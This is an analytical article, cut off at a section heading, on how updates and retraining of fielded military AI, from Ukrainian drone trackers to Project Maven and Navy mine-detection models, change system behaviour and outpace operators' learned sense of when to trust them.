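# Software updates to fielded military AI and the operators who must keep up with them

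## What an update changes and what operators learn to expect

Military drones, target-recognition aids and command systems depend on software, and armed forces now change that software while the equipment is in service, sometimes within weeks of the enemy doing something new. An update here means any change to a fielded system's software that can alter its behaviour. Updates range from changing one number in a settings file to replacing the machine-learning model that picks out vehicles in a video feed. Technicians may install them at a depot or send them to the device over a network, which engineers call an over-the-air update.

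An operator who has worked with a system for months knows roughly when to rely on it. An update can make the system better on average but change the situations in which it fails, so some of what the operator learned is no longer true.

An imaginary pilot flies small explosive-carrying drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. The drone has what Ukrainian crews call last-mile targeting, in which the pilot selects an object on the screen and the software steers towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. For months the tracker has lost vehicles at tree lines, because it follows a patch of pixels that changes when a truck drives into shade or behind branches. The pilot has therefore learned to wait for open ground. Then an update installs a new tracker that keeps its lock on the truck through the trees.

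Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company the Fourth Law makes cheap vision modules for such drones, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the new software recognises a target as it passes through shadows or tree lines, whereas older software locked on to a set of pixels. He cited preliminary results from one brigade in which the share of drones reaching their targets rose from 20% to 80%. A pilot who kept waiting for open ground would give up much of that gain.

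### Kinds of update

A recognition model attaches a confidence score to each object it detects, and the software shows the operator only the objects that reach a threshold. Developers can change the threshold without changing the model. If they lower it from 0.6 to 0.5, objects scoring between 0.5 and 0.6 appear along with everything that appeared before, so the operator sees more real vehicles and more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In both cases, anyone can work out the direction of the change before the first flight, though not its size.

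The effects of adding targets to a system's list are harder to contain. In a system that compares sensor data with stored templates, a new template mostly affects the objects it describes, though it can also match similar objects that used to match something else. Adding a class of target to a neural network usually requires retraining, which has much wider effects. Training adjusts the network's weights together, and these are the numbers, often millions of them, that turn an image into a score. Training the model on trucks under trees can therefore unintentionally change its scores for trucks on a bridge.

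An update to a drone's guidance code can change how the drone acts on what it recognizes without changing the recognition itself. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes long-range strike drones whose onboard software takes over from manual guidance for the final approach. An update that moved this handover a few hundred metres further from the target would give the operator less time to steer, but the boxes marking recognized objects on the screen would look the same.

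When developers replace a model entirely, a setting left unchanged can have a different effect. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) compared the 2017 and 2021 versions of Microsoft's face-recognition service on the same set of historical portraits. With the threshold at 0.50 for both, the older model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the newer one returned 20.

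The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, DoDD 3000.09, calls for review after model updates. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that the directive does not define which updates are "substantial" enough to require revalidation (testing a changed system again to show that it still meets its requirements). The amount of altered code would be a poor measure, since changing one threshold can alter what an operator sees more than full retraining does.

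### From labelled footage to a fielded model and back

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, builds models that find Russian equipment in drone footage. People first label the footage, marking each vehicle and naming its type. Volunteers and private companies did much of this labelling, so the team wrote common standards for things such as resolution and season. Training software then repeatedly runs the model on the labelled images, compares its output with the labels and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error.

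The team then scores the model on a validation set that shares no images with the training data, because a model can do well on pictures it has in effect memorised. The set includes hard cases, such as a tank in another colour, or one hidden in a bush or under an anti-drone net. Avengers and the firms it works with prefer several small models, each for one kind of camera or footage, to a single large one. The small models proved more accurate on drone footage. Drone makers also like them because they run on the cheap chips a drone can carry.

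At release, the developers stop training and copy the weights to the devices. The model is then frozen, meaning its weights do not change between releases. According to CSIS, target recognition software first detects something of interest in the sensor data, then classifies it as a vehicle, a person or a structure, and finally tracks it as it moves. The old tracker in the imaginary pilot's drone failed at the third step.

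A model can lose accuracy without being changed because the world in front of its sensors has changed, which engineers call drift. Avengers trained its first models in 2022 on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely on highways, the unchanged models lost much of their use. An enemy can also cause drift deliberately with decoys and camouflage. A truck crew that starts tying branches to the cab may defeat a tracker that worked the week before.

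The remedy is to retrain the model on new data, away from the battlefield, to produce a new version. This can be quick. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and its developers then upgrade the stations remotely. But people have to collect and label the data and release the new version. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that drones with machine learning still depend on someone to modify and train the model for new environments.

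### Who changes the model, where and when

Fielded systems differ in how much their models change after release. Some models stay the same until they are retired. Others are periodically retrained by engineers in a laboratory or data centre, and the operator receives a new version on a date that someone could announce. The model is frozen between updates, so "frozen" and "retrained" often describe the same product at different times. Other systems learn after activation, which is also called self-learning, online learning or real-time machine learning. These systems change their own models on the device during use, and no engineer chooses the data or tests the result first. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats periodic retraining and online learning as two ways a deployed system changes, and recommends monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration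 control.

Some designs are hard to classify because they keep learning after they are fielded. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) proposes robots of this kind for defence and other dangerous work. It argues that a frozen model degrades on cases slightly outside its training, that laboratory retraining can be too slow or unavailable, and that careless changes to a model in place can erase earlier skills. The design freezes the main networks and adds a separate memory. When the robot succeeds in a slightly unfamiliar situation, such as handling a known object that is farther away than usual, it stores that success as a new entry, and no person labels or approves it. In tests, this raised the rate of successful actions from 74.0% to 87.9%. In simulation, performance on earlier skills fell by only 0.5 percentage points,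 against 11.4 for LoRA, a common method that adapts a model by training a small set of added weights.

The main networks' weights never change in this design, yet the robot comes to behave differently from when its operators first encountered it. A rule based only on weights would classify the robot as frozen, even though, to the person working beside it, it learns after activation.

### How an operator learns when to rely on the system

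Psychologists call a person's working idea of a system a mental model. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes it as organised information about current states and cues that lets a team member anticipate what comes next. The part useful to an operator is a sense of when the system is right or wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) formalizes what a person expects of a model. A model h receives an input x and recommends h(x). Its error boundary is a function f that marks each recommendation as correct or incorrect. The person's mental model m also marks each recommendation as correct or incorrect, but uses only the features the person can observe, which may be fewer than the machine uses. Where m and f disagree, the person either accepts bad advice or rejects good advice.

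In an experiment on how people form mental models of an AI, online workers checked objects on a simulated assembly line with an AI adviser called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the check themselves. Accepting advice made money on average only if Marvin's chance p of being right was above 80%, since 4p must exceed 16(1 − p). So the workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

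In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. After an expensive mistake, the worker began to overrule it on small red circles. The worker then lost money on small blue ones and learned to overrule Marvin on those too, but made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour was irrelevant. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45. A mental model can also be too broad, for instance if a worker distrusts Marvin on all small shapes. When Marvin's errors didn't follow a simple rule, because it also had a 15% chance of error outside its usual pattern, the share of workers who chose well stayed near 50%.

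The pilot's rule about tree lines probably formed in much this way, from hits, misses and false alarms, and it may have been too broad from the start (perhaps the old tracker failed only in low sun). But pilots have worse evidence than Marvin's players, who learned the outcome of every round. If jamming cuts the video before impact, the pilot may never find out whether the drone hit. False alarms always appear on the screen, but a pilot notices a vehicle the software failed to mark only by spotting it unaided. Pilots therefore probably need more than a few dozen attempts to learn where the software fails, and probably know more about its false alarms than about the vehicles it misses.

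An operator's mental model can go out of date when an update changes the system or drift changes its accuracy, and either can happen without any visible sign. Mohanty and colleagues tested silent updates by having 252 people each run eight searches to match American Civil War portraits while the software switched at random between the 2017 and 2021 models. After each search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, which is about chance. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in about 62% of those where it had not.

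They still behaved differently with the newer model, scrolling through fewer results and declaring a match more often, so they were responding to a difference they could not reliably identify. Eight searches, nearly all with different portraits, give little basis for comparison, and an experienced pilot would probably notice if a tracker suddenly kept tracking trucks under trees. But pilots can also blame anything odd on weather, jamming or poor cameras, and a rare new fault is much harder to notice than a large improvement. Suppose the new tracker, which recognises trucks in general, occasionally jumps from one truck to another when two pass under the same trees. A pilot who has noticed only the improvement will start locking on exactly where the new fault occurs.

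### Four answers and what divides them

Some people want to update models as fast as the enemy adapts, arguing that a model that no longer recognises enemy vehicles fails its operator, however well it did in tests. CSIS concludes that recognition models need continuous real-world data to stay accurate. Others would freeze each version and retest it after every change, so that operators and commanders know what they have. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Opponents of weapons that change themselves in use object that these weapons may apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which makes this objection in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), recommends a treaty ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently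 understand, predict and explain. A last group would allow changes within limits set in advance and gather evidence continuously, because certifying a system from scratch after each patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, makes this argument.

These positions overlap, since a state can freeze every version and also ban weapons that change themselves. The ICRC's proposal applies only to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so it does not cover a tracker that follows a truck the pilot has chosen.

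Much of the remaining disagreement concerns facts about people and testing. Rapid updates do more harm than accuracy figures suggest if a better model can make the operator and the machine perform worse together. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports a laboratory case where this happened because the new version made errors where people had learned to trust the old one. A pilot who has read about the new tracker may still hold fire at the tree line out of habit, and how long that habit lasts is an open question. Freezing the software does little harm if testers and instructors can deal with a new version in days, but a lot if they need months while the enemy changes its camouflage. A pilot who moves to another brigade or fights beside an ally may also find the old tracker still in use there.

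## The case for updating as fast as the enemy adapts

The argument for speed starts with weapons that stopped working because the enemy adapted. According to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The figures appear to come from an interview with experts at Dignitas, a Ukrainian fund, rather than from firing records, but even a much smaller drop would have made the shell a poor buy.

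Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Gatopoulos and Arhirova in *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that Ukraine must decide faster than its enemy in battle and that AI is "about our survival". He applied the same reasoning to development in Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, saying the question was "how quickly we build our solutions".

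For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. One Ukrainian said that changes occur "on a weekly basis" and that units must quickly share what they learn. In a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, Justin Bronk and Jack Watling argue that any drone loses effectiveness as the enemy refines its countermeasures. They estimated in 2024 that software, sensors and radios need updating every six to 12 weeks.

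A late update to air defence software can let a new drone go undetected. CSIS reports that Ukraine keeps many radars switched off, because their emissions invite Russian strikes, and turns them on when the Zvook microphone network detects something. If Russia introduces a drone whose sound the Zvook model doesn't recognise, the network may raise no alarm and the radar may stay off.

Camouflage does something similar to cameras, and the enemy needs only paint to cause this kind of drift. By July 2026 Russian trucks had appeared in zebra stripes, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the laboratory, said a model is unlikely to have seen a striped truck in training and so may not recognize one. In the laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, he added that developers would have to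 retrain the classifier on thousands of images of the new paint, after which the Russians could change the pattern again.

### One update, from footage to drone

Public accounts don't include the timing of every step in a single update to a drone's recognition model, but officials and developers have described the steps separately. The example of a model that has begun to miss striped trucks can illustrate how the steps fit together.

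A model can be updated for the enemy's new paint only as fast as people notice it. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* puts the number of Ukrainian drones in the air each day at more than 9,000. Reconnaissance crews can stream their video to VEZHA, a part of the Delta command system where several people watch the same feed and log the vehicles they see. If the model overlooks a striped truck, only a person can log it and add the new paint to the data.

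Someone must then label the images. A developer who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard and uses the pseudonym "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning data and training the model always take the most time and money. He also said good labels matter far more than a good model. If each frame took one minute to label, an assumption that is probably optimistic for blurred drone video, two people would need about a week to label 5,000 frames.

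An approved drone maker can then request footage from Avengers that matches its product, for instance from a certain camera or flight altitude, and retrain its model on that footage inside the ministry's protected system. CSIS describes the small models that Ukrainian firms prefer as quick to retrain, but gives no figure in hours or days.

Who decides to release an update depends on who controls the model. The ministry's team controls the Avengers model that marks vehicles in Delta's video, and can presumably replace it for every viewer at once. A company controls the model in its own guidance module. The military codifies such modules so that units can buy them in quantity, but CSIS describes no equivalent check when a company later changes the software.

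Updates are simplest to deliver to machines that survive their missions. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed ground robots, updates their software remotely every few weeks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026). A small strike drone destroys itself on its first successful flight, so its pilot gets a new AI model when technicians load it onto drones already in stock or when the next crate arrives. A brigade may well hold several versions at once.

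ZIR, which makes a target-recognition kit for strike drones, gives operators video and written instructions, works with drone schools and asks new pilots what gave them trouble. DevDroid keeps a chat open with each unit around the clock, and Charter97, a Belarusian news site, reports that soldiers can get technical help at 3:30 a.m. This helps soldiers who are learning a product or have run into a fault, but CSIS's account of about ten systems mentions no company that tells experienced pilots what a new version does differently.

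### Weeks, months and years

Advocates of speed talk about weeks, but they use the word for very different kinds of change. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the innovation cycle at the front at months, or sometimes weeks. Dozens of drone makers install guidance modules from the Fourth Law. The company's Yaroslav Azhnyuk said in an interview quoted in Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *The Fourth Law* that the modules' software is "continuously being refined", a statement of intent that gives no interval.

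*More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (Axe, 2026) suggests that adapting to the enemy can take years. Ukrainian developers began working on AI guidance to counter jamming in mid-2023, and one company, Twist Robotics, had tested a targeting algorithm even earlier. By Axe's account, the technology began to shape the battlefield only in 2026.

| What changes | Interval | Where the figure comes from |
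|---|---|---|
| Zvook's model, when a new type of drone appears | About a week to collect recordings, then a remote upgrade | CSIS, from its interviews |
| Software on DevDroid's robots | Every few weeks | The company, via RBC-Ukraine |
| Major modifications to long-range strike drones | Four to six weeks | Molloy's study |
| Drone software, sensors and radios in general | Six to 12 weeks | Bronk and Watling's 2024 estimate, via RUSI |
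| Major hardware changes to DevDroid's robots | Every six months | The company, via Charter97 |
| AI guidance against jamming, from first work to wide effect | 2023 to 2026 | Axe |

None of these figures measures the time from a new Russian countermeasure to a new model on a drone. Zvook's one-week figure comes closest, but it covers only the collection of sound recordings, and a microphone station is much easier to reach than a drone in a trench. DevDroid's figures come from the company itself, which sells robots. Its claim to fix faults within minutes concerns programming errors, which an engineer can correct without new training data.

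The evidence on Russian cycles is weaker still, and consists mostly of sightings on particular dates. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert, documented Russian drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. Molloy writes that Ukraine replicated the capability a week later. But a manufacturer told Molloy that their company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 and been held back by the price of cable, then $1,000 for 500 metres. Production of the fibre grew only in 2024 and 2025. The quick response drew on two years of earlier work, and producing the drones in large numbers took another year or so.

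Molloy also describes a slower contest between drones and jammers over radio frequencies. In 2023 most small strike drones used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from 300 or 400 megahertz up to 1,200, and jammer makers could no longer cover the whole range along the front.

A more sceptical report from the Washington think tank CNAS argues that drones gave neither side a decisive edge, partly because each side quickly copied what the other invented. That is a good reason to doubt that fast updates will win the war, but it doesn't undermine the case for them, because a side that stopped updating while the other continued would still fall behind.

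CSIS also makes a case for software in particular, arguing that an enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks but needs much longer to reproduce encrypted software from a captured drone. That seems right about copying, but zebra stripes defeat a recognition model without anyone decrypting it. Encryption may therefore preserve a lead in building such models but do nothing to keep a particular one accurate.

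### What the success figures measure

The most widely used figures for last-mile targeting, also called terminal guidance, come from CSIS, which reports that the range of target recognition has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in good conditions. The distance matters because Russian units protect valuable vehicles with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who can lock on only at 300 metres does so at the edge of the jammed zone. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about a minute to reach the target from 1 kilometre, compared with 18 seconds from 300 metres, and most of that minute passes before the jamming starts.

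CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If so, a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and exposes itself to counterattack less often. These large benefits are the main reason people take the argument for speed seriously.

The figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies told CSIS they were correct, which is some evidence, but they may all have been repeating the same number. No trial compared similar crews flying at similar targets with and without the module. Crews probably save the better drones for larger targets and clearer weather, which would inflate the result. Success is also loosely defined, since operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than hit the weak point of a tank.

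CSIS's figures are also not quite consistent. It describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a pilot who would otherwise hit 20 percent of the time. For one who would hit 10 percent, a rise to the same 70 or 80 percent is an improvement of seven or eight times. CSIS reports elsewhere that highly skilled pilots hit 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand. If the module brought them to 70 or 80 percent too, their hit rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. Azhnyuk claims in dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw* that his company's module makes small strike drones two to three times more effective, which is nearer to that range, although he too is describing his own product.

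All these numbers compare drones that have a guidance module with drones that have none. They support buying the module, but the case for fast updates depends on how much worse a six-month-old version performs than last week's, which they don't measure. Humphreys's account of the stripes suggests that recognition could fall behind quickly without updates, but it explains a mechanism and includes no measurements.

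The Ukrainian ministry said in August 2026 that the detection system trained on its Avengers Labs platform handled more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and found 70% of all targets in real time, Janes reported. Calculating that share requires a count of the targets the software missed, and people who review the same footage will also miss some of the best-hidden ones. The ministry's larger totals, such as the 12,000 targets a week for Avengers cited in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026), show how heavily the military uses the software but leave out its false alarms.

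### Opening the data to companies and allies

If labelled footage sets the pace of updates, more people working on it should make them faster, and Ukraine spent much of 2026 acting on that idea. In January Brave1, the government's cluster for defence start-ups, opened the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers can train and test models on real visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Digital State reports in *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* that the Dataroom runs on software from the American company Palantir and that developers need a security clearance. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Much of their work concerns interceptor drones that hunt Russia's Shahed attack drones.

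On 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Macaulay notes that earlier arrangements gave single companies historical data, while the new one offers many companies footage in near real time. In August the ministry gave Ukrainian firms access to Avengers Labs, which holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from Delta (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The following month it agreed to admit up to 12 British firms. They too must train inside the protected platform and cannot take the data away (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026).

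Tsvok called the Dataroom the place where a developer can learn whether a system works, which is true in a limited sense. A company can run a new version of its model on stored footage before release and see how many of the labelled vehicles it finds, which is far better than sending it out untested. But the footage contains only camouflage that people have already seen and labelled, and the test doesn't involve an operator flying the drone. Allies have a further problem because, as Kostiuk and colleagues point out, a future war is unlikely to have Ukraine's terrain, climate or countermeasures. A British model trained on this footage might start to drift on its first day of use in a different war.

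### Updates that went wrong

Very few public reports from operators describe an update that failed or surprised them. Accounts of updating come mainly from ministries, developers and analysts, and the soldiers they quote mostly praise speed or ask for more of it. There are only indirect signs of trouble. DevDroid advertises its ability to correct programming errors during combat, which means that some errors reach combat. Front-line personnel told Kostiuk and colleagues that they remained cautious about drone swarms despite successful demonstrations, partly because AI systems are hard to use in fast-changing fighting.

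The small number of reports is not very reassuring, because it is what one would expect if bad updates were rare, but also if they were common and hard to recognise. Ukrainian forces and companies both have good reasons not to publicise software faults. More importantly, pilots can easily mistake a software fault for jamming or weather, and the evidence is destroyed with the drone. Someone would have to compare strike records from before and after each release to find out how common bad updates are. Ukraine collects a great many such records (Macaulay gives about 820,000 verified drone strikes for 2025), so people with access to them may be able to make the comparison.

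### Which problems need a new model

Many of the examples that advocates use most often have little to do with recognition models. New weights would not have helped Excalibur, whose problem was the satellite signal, or the American company Skydio's X2 drone, which did badly in Ukraine because it transmitted on fixed frequencies. Skydio had built the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners expected little jamming. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they developed a replacement with a better radio.

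Fibre-optic cable is a hardware answer to jamming, and its use has led to further adaptations. The cable snags on trees, so pilots in wooded country fly more slowly, and soldiers on the ground shoot the drones down with shotguns. *Speed and Risk* (2026) describes a technician in a Ukrainian workshop pointing to the hollow core of a cable spool, where Ukrainians put electronics and Russians put explosives. None of these adaptations involves changing an AI model. One of Molloy's interviewees, who works on long-range strikes, considered tactics more important than the drone, because even the best technology cannot succeed until a crew has mapped the terrain and found a safe corridor. Another described sending a single drone ahead to destroy the jamming station so that the rest could follow.

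Even terminal guidance often needs no retraining. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that basic systems track visual contrast and are not trained to recognize trucks. Stripes are unlikely to disrupt such a tracker much and might even help it work, though it will still lose the truck in shade, as the old tracker in the imaginary pilot's drone did. More advanced modules do use trained models to distinguish types of object. Moving a module to a different aircraft is a separate engineering job. Soldiers cannot swap modules in the field, and ZIR needs between several weeks and a month to fit its kit to a new drone.

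A model needs new weights when the objects or sounds it must recognise change, as with a new engine sound for Zvook or stripes on a truck, or when users want it to recognise something more. The Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision had to train its image-analysis platform's network to find jamming antennas and wheel tracks, and the updated version detects over 30 classes of object, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian Farsight Vision trained a neural network to recognize electronic warfare antennas*.

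Such retraining is more urgent when no person is also looking. Pilots still fly most drones, and a pilot who sees a zebra-striped truck knows it is a truck and can select it by hand. The stripes are far more effective where software searches alone, for example when it screens thousands of hours of video, or on the Hornet drones that Axe describes, which hunt for supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. The case for fast retraining is therefore strongest for the systems with the least human supervision, where people are also least likely to catch an error in a new version before it matters.

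Supporters of fast updates argue that the pilots who remain can keep up. CSIS found that soldiers learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, compared with the three to four weeks that RUSI gives for an operator of traditional remotely piloted weapons. On that view, learning an update takes an afternoon at most. After interviewing a Ukrainian drone instructor, Kostiuk and colleagues concluded instead that armies cannot shorten training cycles and must start them early. Both can be right, because they concern different skills. A soldier can learn in half an hour which switch hands control to the software, but learning where the software fails takes far longer, and a pilot who gets a new version every few weeks may never finish.

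## Model replacement in Project Maven and other United States programmes

The US armed forces run their main targeting software, Maven Smart System, as a central service over military networks, so a single release could change what a whole command sees on the same day. By contrast, a Ukrainian brigade can end up with several versions of one tracker because each version comes installed on the drones. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

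### How a detection reaches a user

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites recorded far more imagery than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the whole programme from Maven Smart System, though people often call both by the same name. The programme includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects in images. Maven Smart System is a Palantir platform that shows those models' output on a map, together with information from many other sources. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources.

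When a vision model finds a possible target in a satellite image or drone video, the platform draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst checks the label. With a few clicks, a user can then turn the detection into a proposed strike. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Palantir connects language models to the platform through a separate layer of software. Users can ask these models questions in ordinary English or have them look for patterns across thousands of detections.

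Engineers can therefore change what a user sees by updating any of several components. A new vision model changes which boxes appear. A new ranking algorithm can move a different aircraft to the top of the list while the boxes stay the same, and a new language model can summarise the same boxes differently. A user who notices an odd recommendation may not know which component has changed.

An analyst may double-check every missile launcher the software reports because the old vision model often mislabelled grain trucks as launchers. If a new model instead mistook bulldozers for tanks, that habit would not catch the errors. On a central platform, the change would affect every analyst with the same habit at once. But engineers who discover the fault can presumably also restore the old model for everyone at once, which is not possible for drones already in the trenches.

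The faster people work, the more harm a fault can do before someone finds it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people may have examined each detection earlier, and Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, but a planner working near that pace has little chance of spotting a new kind of mistake.

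### Who builds and approves the vision models

In 2022 the Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the armed forces, took charge of producing the vision models. Contractors do much of the work. Everforth ECS, which has brought other firms' models into the programme since 2017, says it has delivered more than 1,500 models and validated more than 2,000 over nine years.

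Spread evenly, 1,500 models would be about 14 a month, but this is a poor guide to how often analysts get an update, because the total presumably includes models for new sensors and new kinds of object as well as replacements. Stanley described the process as "we're developing those algorithms, we're pushing them out", without saying how often this happens. These figures don't show whether a Maven model is a few weeks or a few years old.

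By May 2025 the NGA had written formal criteria for accrediting image-analysis models and a standard model card, a short document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs, MeriTalk (2025) reported. The agency had accredited two models by then, one of them from Maven, while Everforth ECS had delivered hundreds. The scheme was new, however, and the contractor's own validation is a separate check. A model card is an obvious place to give users a model's version number and known weaknesses, but it helps analysts only if they can reach it from the yellow box on the screen. CSIS's description of the screen includes the box and the label but no version number, though a public description may simply have left it out.

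On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, made Maven Smart System a programme of record, meaning a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. His memo, described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), also moved the platform's administration and oversight from the NGA to a programme office in the CDAO. It set a deadline of the end of September for the transition. Feinberg wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance.

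The memo also transferred the role of authorising official for the platform, which may matter more for updates. The authorising official accepts the security risk of letting software run on a military network. Feinberg moved this role from the NGA to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Two months earlier, the defence secretary had told the same office to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that are not written into law. The office is therefore responsible for both accepting the platform's security risks and removing obstacles to speed. This will probably shorten the wait for new versions, but it could also lower the standard of evidence, depending on decisions the office makes in private.

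Feinberg's order concerned the platform and left some doubt about what would happen to the vision models. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that in theory nothing would change for the NGA's part of the programme, but that she meant to check. If she is right, one agency still builds the models and another runs the interface through which people use them. An analyst's complaint about false alarms would then have to pass from the second agency to the first before it could influence the next version.

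Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a former naval officer, attributed Maven's rapid growth to its "very little structure" and wondered whether formal status would stifle the innovation that had made it popular. She also expected formal status to push the armed services to organise proper user training and maintenance, which they had neglected while Maven was informal.

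In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match, with about 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS adds that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically since then. The smaller staff is a gain, but staff numbers don't measure how often the yellow boxes are right, or whether this year's model fails in the same places as last year's.

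### Retraining underwater vehicles

The Navy has published figures on how fast it can update a recognition model. Its unmanned underwater vehicles use software to pick out mines and other objects in sensor data. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, said on a page by Latent AI, one of the suppliers, that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Moving to another sea can therefore cause drift, where a model becomes less accurate because new data differ from its training data. A new type of mine can also cause drift.

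The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began working together on automatic target recognition in 2022 because the existing models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, Verdict reported. Their project is called AMMO, short for Automatic Target Recognition using MLOps for Maritime Operations. MLOps is the engineering practice of tracking models, monitoring them in use, retraining them and releasing new versions. The DIU chose five companies to supply the parts of a single pipeline.

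The main test came at an exercise in the autumn of 2023. Crews collected sensor data during the exercise, engineers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated models, according to an official quoted on the website of Domino Data Lab, another supplier. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed for an update fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days.

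The case study *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab* gives different numbers. In it, the time to deploy a model to the vehicles fell from six months to two weeks, a cut of about 92 percent, and the time to retrain one fell from 12 months to two weeks. The accounts may be timing different steps, or the exercise may have gone faster than routine work because engineers were standing by and everyone was focused on one model. In both accounts, the old process took many months and the new one takes days or weeks.

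The case study reports that the pipeline also improved accuracy, but the figures that the Navy and its suppliers advertise all measure speed, and a fast pipeline can still deliver a worse model. A fair test of AMMO would run the old and new models over the same stretch of seabed, count the mines each one missed, and then observe how crews used the results.

In April 2025 the project received a $16.5 million award to develop, deploy and retrain models for underwater vehicles, and its scope was growing beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

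### New commercial models within 30 days

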